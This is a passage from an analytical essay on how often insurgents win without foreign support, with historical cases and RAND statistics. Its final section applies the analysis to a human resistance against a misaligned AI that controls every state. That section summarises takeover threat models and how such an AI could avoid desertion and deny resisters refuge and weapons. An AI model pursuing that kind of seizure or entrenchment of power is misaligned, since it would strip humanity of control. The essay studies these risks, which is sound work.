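The main rival explanation for the collapse is that the Kurds were already losing. The Iraqi army had taken much ground in 1974, and Barzani's growing need for support may have made the Shah more willing to settle. That weakens the claim that the cut-off was independent of the war, but it does not explain why a movement that had held on through the winter collapsed within weeks of the cut-off. Iranian help was almost certainly keeping the front in place.

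It is much less clear that the Kurds could have won with that help. American congressional investigators later concluded that neither the Shah nor the United States had wanted them to win. The collapse also does not show that the Kurds needed a sponsor to fight. Barzani had moved from guerrilla warfare to defending a front, which required heavy weapons that only Iran would provide. Kurdish groups resumed guerrilla attacks in 1976, although on a much smaller scale.

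### Yugoslavia and the Greek communists, 1949

The Greek communists had been fighting the Greek government since 1945, with refuge, weapons and training from Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania. They lost Yugoslavia's support after its leader, Tito, broke with the Soviet Union in 1948 and the Greek party kept its ties to Moscow. Tito closed the border to the insurgents in July 1949. The remaining fighters retreated into Albania, which gave far too little help to sustain them, and the war was over by the end of the year.

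Tito's motive had little to do with the fighting in Greece, but by the time he cut off support, the war had already turned against the insurgents. With substantial American assistance, the Greek army had grown from about 90,000 men in 1946 to nearly 200,000 in 1949, while the insurgents had about 20,000. The army performed poorly until the beginning of 1949, when a new and aggressive commander improved its morale and organisation. By early summer the insurgents were on the defensive. They had also made themselves easier to defeat by switching to conventional tactics in late 1947 and beginning to hold ground against a much larger army.

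Connable and Libicki conclude that the loss of Yugoslav support was essential to the Greek insurgents' collapse, however one weighs the other two causes. The fighting of 1948 supports this conclusion. The army drove the insurgents out of some of their mountain bases that year, but they escaped across the border, regrouped and came back to set up new positions. After July 1949, they could no longer escape into Yugoslavia.

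The Greek army of 1949 was also much better than that of 1948, so the closed border was not the only cause of the insurgents' defeat. They would probably have lost with the border open, but more slowly and perhaps not completely.

In southern Thailand, two Malay Muslim groups had fought the government since the 1960s. By the mid-1980s they were faltering and formed a coalition to recover. Thailand responded by persuading neighbouring Malaysia to deny them refuge. According to Connable and Libicki, their supplies and morale fell immediately, and within a few years the groups no longer mattered militarily. They were already weak when they lost the refuge, so they might have faded anyway. But Malaysia acted because of Thai diplomacy, and the immediate drop in supplies suggests that the refuge had helped them. The insurgency returned around 2001 in a looser form, because the Thai government had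 done little about the grievances behind it.

### The end of the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union affected many rebel groups at once, and it had almost nothing to do with how well any of them were doing. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) classify 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 by the weapons each side used in the first year. In irregular wars, the usual form of insurgency, the government had heavy weapons and the rebels had only light ones.

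These wars accounted for 66% of the civil wars that began between 1944 and 1990 and 26% of those that began afterwards. Their number also fell, from about 1.4 new wars a year to 0.9. We would expect this if superpower help had made many insurgencies possible. But Kalyvas and Balcells argue that the Cold War gave rebels material support, a belief that revolution could succeed, and a military doctrine for achieving it. The belief largely disappeared at the same time as the money, so the decline reflects the loss of both.

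They also followed the irregular wars that were under way when the Cold War ended.

| What happened next | Wars |
|---|---|
| Negotiated end | El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua, Mozambique |
| Continued in a different form | Afghanistan, Angola, Somalia |
| Continued as irregular wars | Cambodia, Peru, Colombia |

The rebels in the last row relied mainly on domestic resources, and Kalyvas and Balcells attribute their persistence to this independence. These rebels form a rough comparison group. They had little foreign support to lose and went on fighting much as before, while wars that had depended on the superpowers ended or changed, as expected if the support mattered. However, ten wars is a small sample, and the groups are not fully distinct, since the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia had received Chinese weapons throughout the 1980s. Independence also did not bring victory, and the rebels in Peru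 and Cambodia eventually lost.

None of the first seven wars ended in the quick defeat of rebels who had lost a sponsor. Governments lost their sponsors too, so this does not contradict the Kurdish and Greek cases. In Afghanistan, the pro-Soviet government weakened and then fell to rebels who had switched to conventional warfare. In Somalia, the national army collapsed after American funding ended. When both sides lose support, the effects partly cancel out, so the outcome shows which side depended more on foreign help but can hide a large effect on each.

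A government can also lose its sponsor for reasons that have little to do with the war. After republicans took power in North Yemen in 1962, Egypt sent at least 40,000 soldiers to defend their government against royalist insurgents backed by Saudi Arabia. The war had been at a stalemate since 1963. In 1967, Egypt withdrew many of its troops to reinforce its army against Israel. The withdrawal probably improved the terms the royalists got, but they still did not win. They negotiated a share of power in the republican government, and the fighting ended in 1970.

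### UNITA and its changing sponsors

UNITA lost sponsors several times in Angola, usually after a change in the war. It first attacked Portuguese targets in 1966, but the Portuguese drove off the first wave and inflicted losses. By the following year, Egypt had replaced China as UNITA's main sponsor, which fits Connable and Libicki's description of China as a fickle sponsor.

Mao's belief in self-reliance may also have led China to lose interest. Connable and Libicki write in a footnote that it led him to reduce or withdraw support from several insurgencies, including those in Angola around 1966 and Vietnam around 1969. If this was the reason, the change in support had less to do with UNITA's performance. The case is still a poor test of the effect of foreign support, because China had given so little. UNITA was weak both before and after the change, and in 1970 it reportedly carried out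 less than 5% of the attacks on Portuguese forces.

UNITA could also lose a sponsor because of military success. It cut an international railway at Teixeira de Sousa, near the Congolese border. Zambia, one of its key supporters, depended on the line for trade, so the attack damaged relations. Zambia only later renewed its support.

The order of events is clearest in 1975 and 1976, when UNITA's foreign funding declined only after its South African allies had withdrawn and it had retreated to its home territory in defeat. A table that listed UNITA as a group that lost its support and failed would be accurate, but readers could wrongly infer that the loss of support caused the failure.

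The later cut-off depended less on the fighting. UNITA fought through the 1980s with American and South African help, which dwindled as the Cold War ended. It lost an election in 1992 and went back to war. Kalyvas and Balcells describe its initial assault as successful, since it captured several cities from a government that had lost its Soviet patron. UNITA also had income from diamonds. Its final defeat came ten years after the election, after the United Nations had imposed sanctions, so the end of superpower support was at most one cause among several.

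### China and the rebels of northern Myanmar

Events in Myanmar complicate the idea that success attracts support. On 27 October 2023, an alliance of three ethnic armed groups launched an offensive in the north against the military government. One of them, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), recruits largely from the ethnic Chinese population along the Chinese border. Many observers believe that China tolerated the offensive because the government had failed to shut down gangs in the area that were defrauding Chinese citizens online.

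The offensive went further than China seems to have wanted. China brokered a ceasefire in January 2024, but fighting resumed in June. In early August the MNDAA captured Lashio, the largest town in northern Shan State and the seat of a regional military command. China then reportedly closed border crossings and cut electricity and other supplies to the group's territory. The MNDAA's leader was reportedly detained in China, although the Chinese government said he was there for medical treatment. The MNDAA agreed to a ceasefire in January 2025 and handed Lashio back to the army in April, with Chinese monitors present.

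Here China acted against rebels who were winning. A neighbour may welcome rebels who put pressure on a government, yet fear the disorder that would follow if the government fell. If this is common, support rises with success up to a point and then falls. Some of the rebels whose sponsors turned on them would then have been stronger than average. Comparing them with rebels who kept their support would understate the value of support, which is the opposite of the bias that arises when sponsors abandon rebels who are losing. This bias is probably rarer, since few rebels get close enough to victory to alarm their sponsors.

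The army had tried and failed for eight months to retake Lashio, so battlefield defeat does not explain why the MNDAA gave it up. Air strikes may have contributed. The group may also have given up Lashio to secure its home region, which it valued more. But the Arakan Army, which belonged to the same alliance, fought mainly in the west, far from the Chinese border. It captured another regional command in December 2024 and kept most of its gains the following year. The MNDAA probably lost Lashio because China could blockade it. The case is therefore stronger evidence of how much a hostile neighbour can harm rebels on its border than of how much Chinese tolerance had helped them.

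## Insurgents who won with little or no foreign help

Some insurgents won with little help from foreign states. Fidel Castro's rebels took power in Cuba in 1959, the National Resistance Army (NRA) captured Uganda's capital in 1986, and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) drove the Ethiopian army out of Eritrea in 1991. All three received some help from abroad, but much less than the insurgents in South Vietnam or the MPLA did.

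One such victory refutes the claim that foreign support is strictly necessary, provided the help was too small to matter, but it doesn't show how often unsupported insurgents win. Three winners could come from ten attempts or from 200. The count of attempts has to include losers such as Kenya's Mau Mau rebels, who fought the British without a sponsor in the 1950s, often with homemade guns. The victories are more useful for finding out what took the place of a sponsor and why the rebels didn't have one.

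### Cuba, 1956 to 1959

Castro prepared his expedition in Mexico with money from Cuban exiles, including former president Carlos Prío. He landed in December 1956 with 81 companions. Within days, the army had killed, captured or scattered most of them, and about 20 regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains.

Exiles in the United States went on raising money and smuggling weapons. Foreign governments also helped a little. Costa Rica's president, José Figueres, helped send a planeload of arms in March 1958, and Venezuelan officials sent another that December. The dictator, Fulgencio Batista, fled on 1 January 1959, so the Venezuelan rifles reached Castro's rebels when they were already winning. A dataset that counts any state aid would list Castro as a winner with foreign support, partly because of a shipment that his success had attracted.

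Most of what a foreign sponsor might have provided came from inside Cuba. An underground movement in the cities sent recruits, money and supplies, and the rebels taxed sugar producers. They took many of their weapons from the army. In the summer of 1958, Batista sent roughly 10,000 soldiers against perhaps 300 fighters in the Sierra Maestra. The offensive failed, and the rebels captured hundreds of weapons. These numbers are rough, and Connable and Libicki warn against assuming that either Castro or Batista kept accurate data. Connable and Libicki regard the defection of army officers in 1958 as the sign that the war had reached its tipping point.

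The United States stopped arms deliveries to Batista in March 1958. Connable and Libicki list Cuba with South Vietnam as a case in which a sponsor crippled a government by withdrawing support. The comparison is doubtful if they mean that the army ran short of weapons, because Batista bought arms from Britain and the Dominican Republic, and his soldiers were far better armed than the rebels that summer. The embargo probably did more harm by convincing officers that the Americans had given up on Batista. It was also partly a reaction to the regime's brutality and unpopularity, so it can't explain why the regime was already in trouble.

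### Eritrea up to 1991

Ethiopia annexed Eritrea in 1962. The Eritrean Liberation Front (ELF) fought the early years of the war for independence. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF) broke away from the ELF in the 1970s and defeated it in 1981 with the help of rebels from the neighbouring Ethiopian region of Tigray.

The ELF had received weapons and training from China and help from several Arab states. The EPLF got much less. In *Inside the EPLF*, the journalist Dan Connell writes that the EPLF steadily improved its military capacity despite the "continuing absence of sustained external support". The encyclopedia entry *Eritrean People's Liberation Front* reports that most of its money came from Eritreans abroad and most of its supplies from Ethiopian weapons seized after battles. Ethiopia received more than $11 billion in Soviet military funding and arms from 1977 onwards, and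 the EPLF captured some of those arms.

The EPLF also had access to Sudan. *Eritrea 1960–94*, a study for the US Army War College (Chelli, 2024), records that the Eritrean insurgents had a militarily significant foreign sanctuary, mainly in Sudan, where they could retreat, regroup and receive aid. After a Soviet-supplied Ethiopian counteroffensive in 1978, the EPLF withdrew to the mountains of northern Eritrea and dug in along a defensive line. The Sudanese border was behind that line, and food and other supplies came across it. A Los Angeles Times (1988) report from the mountains, written as famine threatened again, portrayed a movement that wanted to build an efficient, self-reliant nation. The EPLF's self-reliance was real, but it would have been much harder to maintain if Sudan had sealed the border or let Ethiopian troops attack from the rear.

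Eritrea is therefore good evidence that insurgents can beat a large, well-supplied army without a state to arm and pay them, but poor evidence that they can do so without a foreign refuge. The EPLF also did not defeat the Ethiopian state alone. It took Asmara, the capital of Eritrea, while a Tigrayan-led coalition took Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, with some Eritrean help. Chelli mistakenly credits Eritrean rebels with capturing Addis Ababa.

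### Uganda, 1981 to 1986

Yoweri Museveni went to war after Uganda's election of December 1980, which he said the winners had rigged. On 6 February 1981 his group attacked the Kabamba barracks to get guns, and many of its later raids had the same purpose, according to EBSCO's *Museveni Captures Kampala*. UCDP puts the group at 35 people at the first attack, around 900 by the end of the year and some 20,000 shortly before it took Kampala in January 1986.

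Of the three groups, the NRA had the most direct help from a foreign government. Museveni visited Libya in June 1981 and met its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. He received military support, according to a history published by the Embassy of Japan in Uganda. UCDP calls the Libyan arms "much needed". A shipment too small to affect most wars could have made a big difference to a few hundred fighters with hardly any guns.

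Still, Gaddafi's favour can't have been enough on its own. He chaired talks meant to unite the NRA with two other Ugandan rebel groups, the UFM and the UNRF, but the alliance failed and neither of the other groups took power. Unless Libya gave the NRA much more than it gave them, the NRA must have had other advantages.

One was its base in the Luwero Triangle, which began only about 65 kilometres north of the capital. The NRA fought mainly there, and for most of the war it had no refuge across a border. Secret village councils supplied food and intelligence, and elected councils took over local administration where the government was no longer present. Museveni came from the south-west, but he chose to fight among the Baganda, the country's largest ethnic group, who had never forgiven President Milton Obote for abolishing their kingdom. He also made Yusufu Lule, a former president from that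 group, chairman of the movement's political wing.

The government's conduct probably helped him too. Its army treated civilians outside its internment camps in Luwero as guerrillas or sympathisers, and Country Studies' *The Second Obote Regime* describes soldiers stealing the roofs, doors and door frames of farmhouses. The army was better equipped than the NRA and had British assistance, as Cultural Survival notes, but it was busy in the north-west, where Obote's predecessor Idi Amin had drawn much of his support. In July 1985 some of the army's officers overthrew Obote. By then an NRA column had walked about 200 kilometres to the Rwenzori Mountains, and the group was taking over western Uganda.

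Cuba and Uganda fit the exception that O'Neill allowed for incompetent governments. Batista's officers abandoned him and Obote's deposed him, so neither case shows that unsupported insurgents can beat a government whose army remains loyal and effective. Eritrea comes closer to showing this, because the Ethiopian army was huge and fought on for years after heavy losses. But Ethiopia had a failed coup in 1989, and its army had to fight other rebels too.

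### How the three appear in the data

In the RAND data, insurgents with no outside support won only one of 13 decided wars. The table behind the figure gives only totals, so it doesn't identify that war. Connable and Libicki treat both Cuba and Eritrea as insurgent victories, but at most one of them can be the unsupported win. They left Uganda out of the study, along with 50 other conflicts, many of which they considered closer to coups or civil disturbances.

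Cuba seems a better guess than Eritrea for the one winner without outside support, though it may be neither. The RAND list has a single entry for Eritrea from 1960 to 1993, which covers both the ELF and the EPLF, and the ELF's Chinese weapons would be hard not to count as outside support. The book also gives a different number in the same chapter, where a passage puts the figure at three wins out of 18 for insurgents with no outside support. If that is right, Cuba and Eritrea could both be among the three.

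The coding rule leaves a lot to judgement, and decisions about small amounts of help can change the success rate of unsupported insurgents. RAND's analysts recorded help from states or private groups only if it was "of material significance". Someone who thinks the exiles' money and the Costa Rican flight mattered would move Cuba out of the unsupported group. If Cuba is the single winner, this would leave unsupported insurgents with no wins in 12 decided wars. If the analysts had instead included Uganda and judged the Libyan arms insignificant, unsupported insurgents would have won two of 14.

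Other datasets would classify the same groups differently. Under Rubin and Malone's broader rule, the NRA would count as sponsored because of the Libyan arms alone. The Dupuy Institute's looser category, "primarily indigenous", allows some foreign help and describes all three movements fairly well. Insurgents in that category won seven wars and lost 11, with five unclear outcomes, while those with considerable outside support won five and lost nine.

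The Dupuy figures also include some interventions and peacekeeping operations, so they aren't directly comparable with RAND's. But part of the disagreement probably comes from how each classifies insurgents who had a little help. RAND's one in 13 describes insurgents who got no help that the analysts thought worth recording, and some foreign government or group of exiles usually sends successful movements something before the war ends.

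### Why they had no committed sponsor

If sponsors pass over weak groups, the unsupported groups should mostly be ones that would have lost anyway. Castro and Museveni both looked likely to lose at first, and foreign governments had little reason to back them. Castro had 20 survivors in the mountains, and Museveni began with 35 people attacking a barracks. If they had no major sponsor because they looked unpromising, the sponsors misjudged them, since both men took power within about five years.

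Such mistakes limit how much selection can explain. To the extent that foreign governments can't tell which tiny group will grow, their choices in the first year of a war will be only weakly related to who eventually wins. Selection should be stronger later, when everybody can see which groups have survived. The Venezuelan flight to Cuba and France's open alliance with the American rebels after Saratoga both fit this pattern.

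Some insurgents reject the conditions that come with help. In late 1957, Cuban exile groups in Miami, including Prío's, formed a common front with people who claimed to represent Castro's movement. Castro repudiated the pact, partly because it did not explicitly reject foreign intervention. He was willing to take money and weapons but not to let others decide who would govern after Batista. Groups that can refuse such terms are probably stronger or better led than average, so their victories are weak evidence of how an ordinary group would do alone.

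The EPLF asked for foreign help even though it made a principle of self-reliance. In 1971, diplomats from the Eritrean independence movement sought support from George H. W. Bush, then the American ambassador to the United Nations. India was backing the secession of Bangladesh at the time, and Bush told the diplomats that they needed an "African India".

The Eritrean rebels never found a major foreign sponsor, more because of world politics than because of how well they fought. The United States was Ethiopia's main military supplier until the mid-1970s, and the Soviet Union then took its place. The Organisation of African Unity had its headquarters in Addis Ababa, and its members, many of which had separatists of their own, had agreed to respect the borders they inherited at independence. China stopped helping the Eritrean Liberation Front in the early 1970s, when Ethiopia recognised the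 government in Beijing.

Of the three movements, the EPLF is therefore the closest to a capable group that foreign states would not sponsor however promising it looked. Its victory supports the view that such a group can do much better than the average unsupported insurgency. Connable and Libicki count six insurgent victories and 13 government victories in wars for secession or autonomy. In three of the six, a powerful outsider backed the insurgents (India in Bangladesh, Russia in Moldova and NATO in Kosovo), but the EPLF won without such a backer.

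Biafra's defeat is a reason not to read too much into the victory of Eritrea's EPLF. Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967 and faced the same African hostility to new borders, while Britain and the Soviet Union both armed the Nigerian government. It had slightly more state support than the EPLF, including some French weapons and recognition by four African governments, but it lost within three years. Biafra fought a largely conventional war and was soon surrounded, whereas the EPLF could retreat to mountains with a border behind them. Geography and the way each movement fought probably explain the different outcomes, since both were politically isolated.

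### Foreign influence on the other side

A dataset that records only aid to rebels will miss much of how foreign states affected these wars. In Eritrea, the EPLF's fortunes changed twice in two years for reasons unrelated to any aid it received. In 1977 Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region, far from Eritrea. Ethiopia had to send troops there, and the Eritrean fronts captured most of Eritrea's towns. Soviet weapons and Cuban soldiers then helped Ethiopia defeat the Somalis in early 1978, and the Ethiopian army turned north and retook most of the towns.

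New World Encyclopedia's *Eritrean War of Independence* notes that Soviet help to Ethiopia ended with the changes in Moscow at the close of the 1980s. The dates suggest that this did not decide the war. In March 1988, while Ethiopia was still receiving Soviet arms, the EPLF broke through the Ethiopian front at Afabet and captured a large stock of heavy weapons. The loss of Soviet aid probably brought the end forward, and it may also have stopped Ethiopia from recovering as it had in 1978.

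Foreign states influenced the war in Uganda before it began. Tanzania invaded in 1979 to overthrow Idi Amin, and Museveni's earlier rebel group, Fronasa, fought on its side. Fronasa veterans made up the whole force that attacked Kabamba, and others deserted from the national army to join them. The NRA also included about 500 Rwandan refugees, descendants of Tutsis who had fled purges. None of this counts as support for the NRA, which did not yet exist when Tanzania invaded, but without it Museveni would have started with fewer experienced fighters, perhaps none.

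Much of the equipment that insurgents captured in these wars had come from the government's foreign sponsor. Cuban rebels took American-made guns from Batista's army, and the EPLF drove captured Soviet tanks. Insurgents can only supply themselves this way if the enemy has supplies to lose and soldiers who will abandon them.

Even an insurgency without foreign support could therefore benefit from events abroad. Its enemy's foreign suppliers could lose interest, its enemy's neighbours might attack, and its own supporters could send money from other countries. Every insurgency on record had at least one of these possibilities, because all of them took place in a world of many states.

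## What the record can say about resistance to a dominant AI

If one AI system held power over every government, a human resistance would have no foreign sponsor, no refuge across a border and no hope that a neighbouring state would attack its enemy. Insurgents without foreign support have usually lost. But many of them had no sponsor because they looked weak, whereas this resistance would have none because no independent state was left. The past win rate of unsupported insurgents is therefore a doubtful guide to its chances, especially since the incumbent would be an AI.

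### The scenario

Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, controls every state. Some of the surviving humans organise to fight it, but no government remains that could arm or shelter them.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, made an early case that AI could become dominant. Karnofsky argued that AI could win even if each system were no more capable than a skilled person, because there could be so many copies. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he used, the computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, which is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and acquire property where nobody could shut them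 down, then build or take over enough weapons to win.

Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The last two outcomes would leave people alive who might resist. He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that AI systems would coordinate against humanity. His calculation is a reason to doubt that humans' numbers would keep them safe, but it doesn't show that AI systems would want to fight or would act together.

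Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They titled their chapter on a conflict with superintelligent AI "We'd Lose", and the online *Resources for Chapter 6* explains why they think trying to counter or contain such an AI would be risky. A reviewer who mostly agrees with them stresses in *Book Review* that they mean the book's title literally. If they are right, nobody would be left to resist, so a scenario with survivors is more hopeful than theirs.

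It is plausible, however, that some people would survive. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that it would be very hard, though not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To kill everyone, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human support.

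Surviving is much easier than resisting. Billions of people living under an AI government and 800,000 scattered survivors of an epidemic both fit the scenario, but their chances of resisting successfully would be very different.

The question of resistance to a dominant AI arises only if an AI could take power, which some sceptics doubt. A reviewer for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, says Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in some cases.

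Most research on loss of control concerns an earlier stage, when governments can still act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread through so many systems. But in that exercise the AI is the insurgent, and states still exist.

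*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and developers. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts which laws and policies could make a catastrophe less likely. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and limiting the damage. A brief search found no published work that applies insurgency statistics to a dominant AI.

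### The win rate if nobody had a sponsor

In the invented example of 200 insurgencies, half of them strong and half weak, 60 strong groups and 10 weak ones would win if none had foreign support, a win rate of 35%. A researcher who could see only the unsupported groups would estimate 20% in cases A and C, where sponsors picked winners, which is 15 points too low. In case B, where sponsors backed underdogs, the estimate would be 50%, which is 15 points too high.

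A researcher who knew the true effect of support could correct either error:

*win rate with no sponsors = overall win rate − share of groups supported × average effect of support on those groups*

In case C, insurgents win 45% of all wars, half of the groups have support, and support adds 20 percentage points to a group's chance of winning. If no group had a sponsor, the win rate would be 45 − 0.5 × 20 = 35%. The same calculation gives 35% in case B. In case A, support has no effect, so the win rate would not change.

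Nobody knows the effect of support in real wars, but the formula still gives a range. In Connable and Libicki's RAND data, insurgents won 26 of the 54 decided wars, or 48%. Those with no outside support won one of 13, or 8%, so those with some support, from states or private groups, won 25 of 41, or 61%. Private help must count as support here because a dominant AI would leave no emigrants beyond its reach to send money.

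If support had no effect on who won, insurgents would still have won 48% of the wars without it. If there was no selection, the supported groups would have done as badly without help as the unsupported groups did, and insurgents would have won about 8%.

| Effect of support on the groups that had it | Their win rate without it | Win rate of all insurgents with no sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 48% |
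| Half of the 53-point gap | 34% | 28% |
| The whole gap | 8% | 8% |
| More than the gap, so that every supported winner needed it | 0% | 2% |

The last row shows that the win rate without foreign support could be below 8%. If sponsors mostly backed underdogs, the supported groups would have won less than 8% of their wars without help. In the extreme case they would have won none, which leaves one victory in 54. The rate without support could also exceed 48% if support harmed rebels on average, for example by making them dependent on it, but that seems unlikely given the evidence that foreign troops help rebels win.

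For ordinary wars, the answer probably lies between 8% and 48%, since both selection and real effects seem to contribute to the gap. It is hard to be more precise because one victory in 13 is compatible with a true win rate from about 0.2% to 36%. Connable and Libicki's other figure for unsupported insurgents, three wins in 18, would raise the lower end of the range from 8% to 17%.

The range also assumes, among other things, that the same 54 wars would have happened without any prospect of foreign help. If the weaker movements had decided not to fight without that prospect, the win rate among the rest would be higher, although fewer insurgents would win in total.

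Another assumption is that every war with a clear winner would still have had one without support. Some insurgents who won might instead have fought to a stalemate or settled for concessions. The data also leave out 19 wars that ended in such mixed outcomes. Counting these as failures to win lowers the range to between 6% and 36%.

The calculation also removes foreign support from the rebels but not from governments. In a world without sponsors, governments would lose their backers too, and governments that had depended on that support would be easier to defeat. A dominant AI would presumably need no backer, so a resistance could not expect this advantage.

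### Why the range does not carry over to an AI

In all 54 wars, people fought human governments or occupiers. Using the range for an AI is a problem of transport, which means applying a finding outside the setting where it was observed.

Researchers can sometimes solve such problems by giving more weight to the cases that resemble the new setting. Suppose insurgents without sponsors won 30% of their wars against occupiers who could go home and 5% against governments with nowhere to go, and fought equal numbers of each. Their overall win rate would be 17.5%, but the better estimate for a war against a new government with nowhere to go would be 5%. This works only because some of the past wars were against governments of that kind.

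Every past incumbent had to deal with other states, so the overlap condition fails completely. The record contains no comparable cases to give more weight to, and adding more insurgencies of the usual kind would not supply any.

Incumbents in the past could also tire. Connable and Libicki found that impatience was endemic among foreign powers that helped governments fight insurgents. After the Vietcong launched the Tet Offensive in 1968, American and South Vietnamese forces probably crippled the insurgency, but the offensive also broke the political will of the United States. The number of American troops in Vietnam fell from more than 530,000 that year to little more than 35,000 by 1972.

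Some insurgents got much of what they wanted after losing the fighting. France seemed to have beaten the Algerian insurgents in the 1950s, yet Algeria became independent in 1962. Britain suppressed the Mau Mau, who had no foreign sponsor, and still left Kenya in 1963.

A dominant AI would have no voters and no home country to return to. A comment on the LessWrong post *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that it would also be in no hurry, since it would probably keep control once it gained it and could take billions of years to carry out its plans. Cases in which occupiers went home because their voters were tired of the war are therefore no evidence that an AI would withdraw, though it might still decide that some region was not worth holding and leave the people there alone.

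Desertion is another common route to insurgent victory that an AI might prevent. When insurgents start to look like winners, neutral people and the government's own supporters change sides at an increasing rate. In March 1992, for example, General Abdul Rashid Dostum defected with his entire Uzbek militia, which proved fatal to the Afghan government. The CIA analysts' list of signs that a government is close to falling, which Connable and Libicki reproduce, includes soldiers who desert, civil servants who stop coming to work and civilians who stop passing on intelligence.

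All of those signs depend on people. An AI that relied on machines for its fighting, administration and surveillance could not lose power in this way. If it still needed human technicians, guards or informers, they could desert it much as Batista's officers deserted him. Vermeer's condition that an AI must be able to run without people matters for resistance as well as for extinction, because an AI that did not meet it would have a weakness that past insurgents knew how to exploit.

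Insurgencies may not be the right comparison. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the danger of superhuman AI using reference classes, which are sets of past events that its arrival might resemble. The six he summarises include the emergence of more intelligent species, earlier inventions and defective products, but not insurgencies or occupations. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would control were much higher, at 5% to 60%, which gives some support to a scenario in which people survive alongside powerful AI.

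Freitas-Groff observes that we should worry more about AI the more we rely on the comparison with humanity's effect on other animals. The choice of comparison also matters for resistance. Comparing AI to a foreign occupier suggests that the weaker side sometimes wins, while comparing it to humans spreading among large wild animals suggests that it doesn't. We can't tell from insurgency statistics which comparison is better.

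### Arms, refuge, training and diplomatic pressure

Losing foreign support would hurt a resistance more in some ways than in others, because some kinds of help would be easier to replace.

Arms would be available at first. In the Iraqi province of Anbar, insurgents had a nearly limitless supply of weapons from prewar bunkers and caches, and the world's armies would leave far more behind. Fighters would struggle to replace what they used up or lost. North Vietnam could absorb heavy losses because its sponsors replaced them. Connable and Libicki cite figures of more than 1.9 million small arms sent by China between 1964 and 1975, and when the North Vietnamese lost much of their equipment in a 1972 offensive, China increased its aid to replace it.

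Cuban and Eritrean rebels relied on captured weapons, but such weapons might not make up for a lack of foreign support in a fight against a dominant AI. The AI could build weapons that only it could operate, or disable any that it lost.

Insurgents would have no foreign refuge, because an AI that ruled both sides of a border could cross it without risking conflict with a neighbour. Involuntary sanctuary would also disappear, since there would be no separate host government.

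A resistance might still have an internal sanctuary in places the AI did not watch or did not bother to control. Mao's communists survived their worst period by retreating to such a sanctuary at the end of the Long March. The share of the world that remained out of reach would depend on the AI's sensors and its supply of machines, and past wars provide no evidence about either. Vermeer gives some reason to think that some places would remain out of reach. He considers isolated communities the main obstacle to killing everyone with disease, because the AI would have to find and reach them.

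Foreign training would be the easiest form of support to do without, at least in the early years, because many survivors would have served in armies. The insurgents in Anbar needed little instruction for the same reason. But fighting humans might prepare them poorly for fighting an AI. Keels and colleagues found that rebels did better when their trainers had fought in a successful rebellion, and no trainer would have won one against an AI. As the veterans died, the resistance would also have to teach their skills to new fighters without safe places to do so.

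Diplomatic pressure would be impossible, since no outside government could impose sanctions, refuse to sell the AI equipment or recognise the resistance. Peace terms would also be harder to secure. In North Yemen, a settlement took effect only after three years of negotiation and intervention by the United Nations and several states in the region. An AI might offer concessions to a resistance that caused it enough trouble, but no outside party could enforce them.

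Byman and colleagues list safe haven, money, political backing and direct military help as the most useful forms of outside support. A resistance could find weapons and instructors among the survivors much more easily than it could replace a foreign haven, a friendly government or a foreign army. The support hardest to replace is therefore mostly the kind that has helped past rebels most.

### Three readings of the evidence

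Pessimists can cite RAND's 2010 announcement of *How Insurgencies End*, which states without qualification that insurgents need external support to survive and also need sanctuary. If that is true of insurgents fighting human governments, a resistance with neither would seem to have no chance against an AI.

The best case for pessimism rests less on the one victory in 13 than on why insurgents lose. Connable and Libicki think most fail because even weak states are usually stronger, better organised and more professional than their opponents. A dominant AI would have these advantages to a greater degree. The rebels who overcame them with little foreign help did so because soldiers deserted, the government had other enemies, or they could retreat across a border. Rebels would have none of these openings against an AI that ruled everywhere and used machines as soldiers.

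This argument is strong, but mostly because of what it assumes about the AI. If hundreds of millions of capable AI systems acted together, a resistance would be in serious trouble even if many past rebels had won without foreign support. The British army's defeat of the Mau Mau would hardly show that an AI was safe from rebellion if that AI turned out to be fragile. Past insurgencies therefore make the pessimists' conclusion only a little more credible.

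Others can reply that selection makes the record of unsupported insurgents look worse than it should. A resistance to a dominant AI would lack a sponsor because none existed, not because it was weak, and it might include movements as capable as those that attracted foreign help in the past. The estimate should then start from the rate at which all insurgents would win without support, rather than the win rate of those that sponsors passed over. In the invented example, this raises the estimate from 20% to 35%, and a movement that we knew to be strong would have a 60% chance. The EPLF won in Eritrea even though world politics had left it without a major sponsor.

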